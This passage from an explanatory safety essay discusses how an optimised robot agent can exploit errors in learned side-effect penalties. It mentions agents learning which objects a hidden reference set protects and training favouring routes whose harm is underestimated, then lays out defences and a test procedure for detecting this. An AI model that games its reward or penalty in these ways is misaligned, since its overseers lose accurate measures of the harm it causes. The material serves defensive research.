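**A memory of known damage.** Gao and colleagues store states in which their agents incurred costs, and raise the predicted cost of similar states. This brought the predictions close to the true costs and greatly reduced violations of the cost limit in eight simulated tasks. Adding a constant to every prediction worked less well because it lowered performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A designer could similarly raise the robot's penalty near states where the robot has broken something before. That would not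 protect against new kinds of damage, and it requires a measure of similarity that distinguishes driving past the vase from driving into it.

**Hidden or refreshed reference states.** Hiding a fixed set of reference states from the robot helps only a little, because the robot can gradually learn from its penalties during training which objects the set protects. Drawing a new set regularly makes it harder for the robot to rely on a gap. Yang and colleagues similarly left out a random part of their list of grading criteria at each training step. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria reduced the later decline from 21.5 points to 16.4. On medical questions, leaving out 60% gave slightly worse results than leaving out none.

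They applied the same selection to all answers to a question at each step so that the scores remained comparable. A designer should likewise use the same reference states for all the plans the robot compares. But drawing new reference states only changes which states the penalty checks. If the network overestimates the reachability of every goal in which the vase is whole, every new sample will contain the same error.

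The designer can also keep the robot close to a trusted policy whose behaviour people have already observed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes earlier experiments with language models in which true reward first rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the original policy, then declined. Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires a measure of true reward. Even small departures may be unsafe. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased with distance at every checkpoint, so gentler optimisation only slowed the increase.

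Quantilization is a stricter limit, in which the agent samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the trusted policy's actions instead of taking the best one. A harmful outcome is then at most 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy breaks the vase in one run in 1,000 and the robot samples whole runs from the top 1%, the robot breaks the vase in at most one run in ten. Krakovna and colleagues object that quantilization does not consistently remove the incentive for side effects, because the agent still sometimes samples harmful actions. Quantilization also cannot find a good plan that the trusted policy would practically never follow.

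### A test procedure

None of these defences removes the need to measure how the penalty performs under optimisation. A designer could combine methods from the studies above as follows:

1. **Compare the estimates with exact values in small worlds.** The designer can follow Zhao and colleagues here, but should use the same network design and training method as in the large environment, and compare both the reachability values and the final penalties.
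2. **Report errors separately for reachable and unreachable pairs.** If 2% of pairs are unreachable and the network gives all of them a reachability of 0.9, its average error can be as low as 0.018. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with Robometer. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.
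3. **Try known irreversible acts.** The estimator should assign them a substantial penalty, and assign a small one to comparable acts that the robot can undo, such as moving a chair.
4. **Measure harm independently.** The agent should never train on this measure. In a simulator, it can be a count of broken or blocked objects, or a score like the one in SafeLife.
5. **Check the initial policy.** Before training with the penalty, run the robot, label the harmful runs, and calculate every run's task reward minus its estimated penalty. If the harmful runs score above the average of the runs they could replace, training is likely to make them more common. Luo and colleagues' version of this check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts.
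6. **Increase the optimisation.** Train for longer, let the planner compare more plans, or use a stronger learning algorithm, and record the estimated penalty and the measured harm at each stage.

For the third step, the designer can use Hu's score for how well an estimator separates reversible from irreversible steps. The score is the probability that a random irreversible step receives a higher danger estimate than a random reversible one. Hu's embedding scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in four environments, while a recent alternative scored between 0.39 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score depends only on how the estimates rank, so it would not change if every penalty were a hundred times too small. The designer must also check the size of the penalties.

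The acts should cover the gaps that a robot could exploit:

| Act | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| Break each object in turn | Missing reference states or merged states |
| Break the vase in a familiar room, then in an unfamiliar one | False reachability |
| Put the vase on a slow belt near the end of an episode | Delayed harm |
| Jam the door of a distant storeroom | Short horizon |
| Break the vase in the dark | Low estimates from the baseline state |
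| Break the vase in 1,000 episodes, then recompute the first penalty | Changes to the stored states |

A simulator also lets the designer change one object at a time. Luo and colleagues did this to repair their reward. After each attempt, they put the objects the instruction did not name back in their original places, rendered new images and scored those. Training on this reward no longer noticeably increased wrong-drawer failures. The same repair would be wrong for a side-effect penalty, because it hides the damage the penalty should detect. As a test, however, the designer could restore only the vase in the final state and recompute the penalty. The difference between the two penalties shows how much the broken vase contributes to the estimated penalty.

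The independent measure can also be wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a measure look exactly like an error shared by all the networks in an ensemble. They solve this by using two measures whose errors are independent, such as a simulator's record and a person's labels of the video.

Lindner and colleagues recommend testing side-effect penalties in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where the agent will work, including deliberately extreme situations. Each stage needs many training runs. If none of 50 independently trained robots breaks the vase, the share of training runs that produce a vase-breaking robot could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

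If the estimated penalty falls as optimisation increases while the measured harm stays the same or rises, this suggests exploitation. For example, the vase might break in 80% of episodes throughout training while the average estimated penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.15. If both stay constant, the estimates may be poor or β too low, but there is no sign that the agent is selecting favourable errors. If the estimator keeps learning during the test, its estimates can change even when the robot's behaviour does not, so the designer should use the same frozen copy of the estimator to compute the penalties for all stages.

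A control group trained with exact penalties in a small world can help separate harm caused by the estimates from harm caused by other settings, such as β or the discount factor. The designer can also test for selection by comparing the network's errors on the routes the robot chose with its errors on random routes that do the same damage. If the penalties are too low by similar amounts on both sets of routes, the estimator is simply unreliable. If they are much lower on the chosen routes, the optimisation has favoured routes whose penalties the network underestimates.
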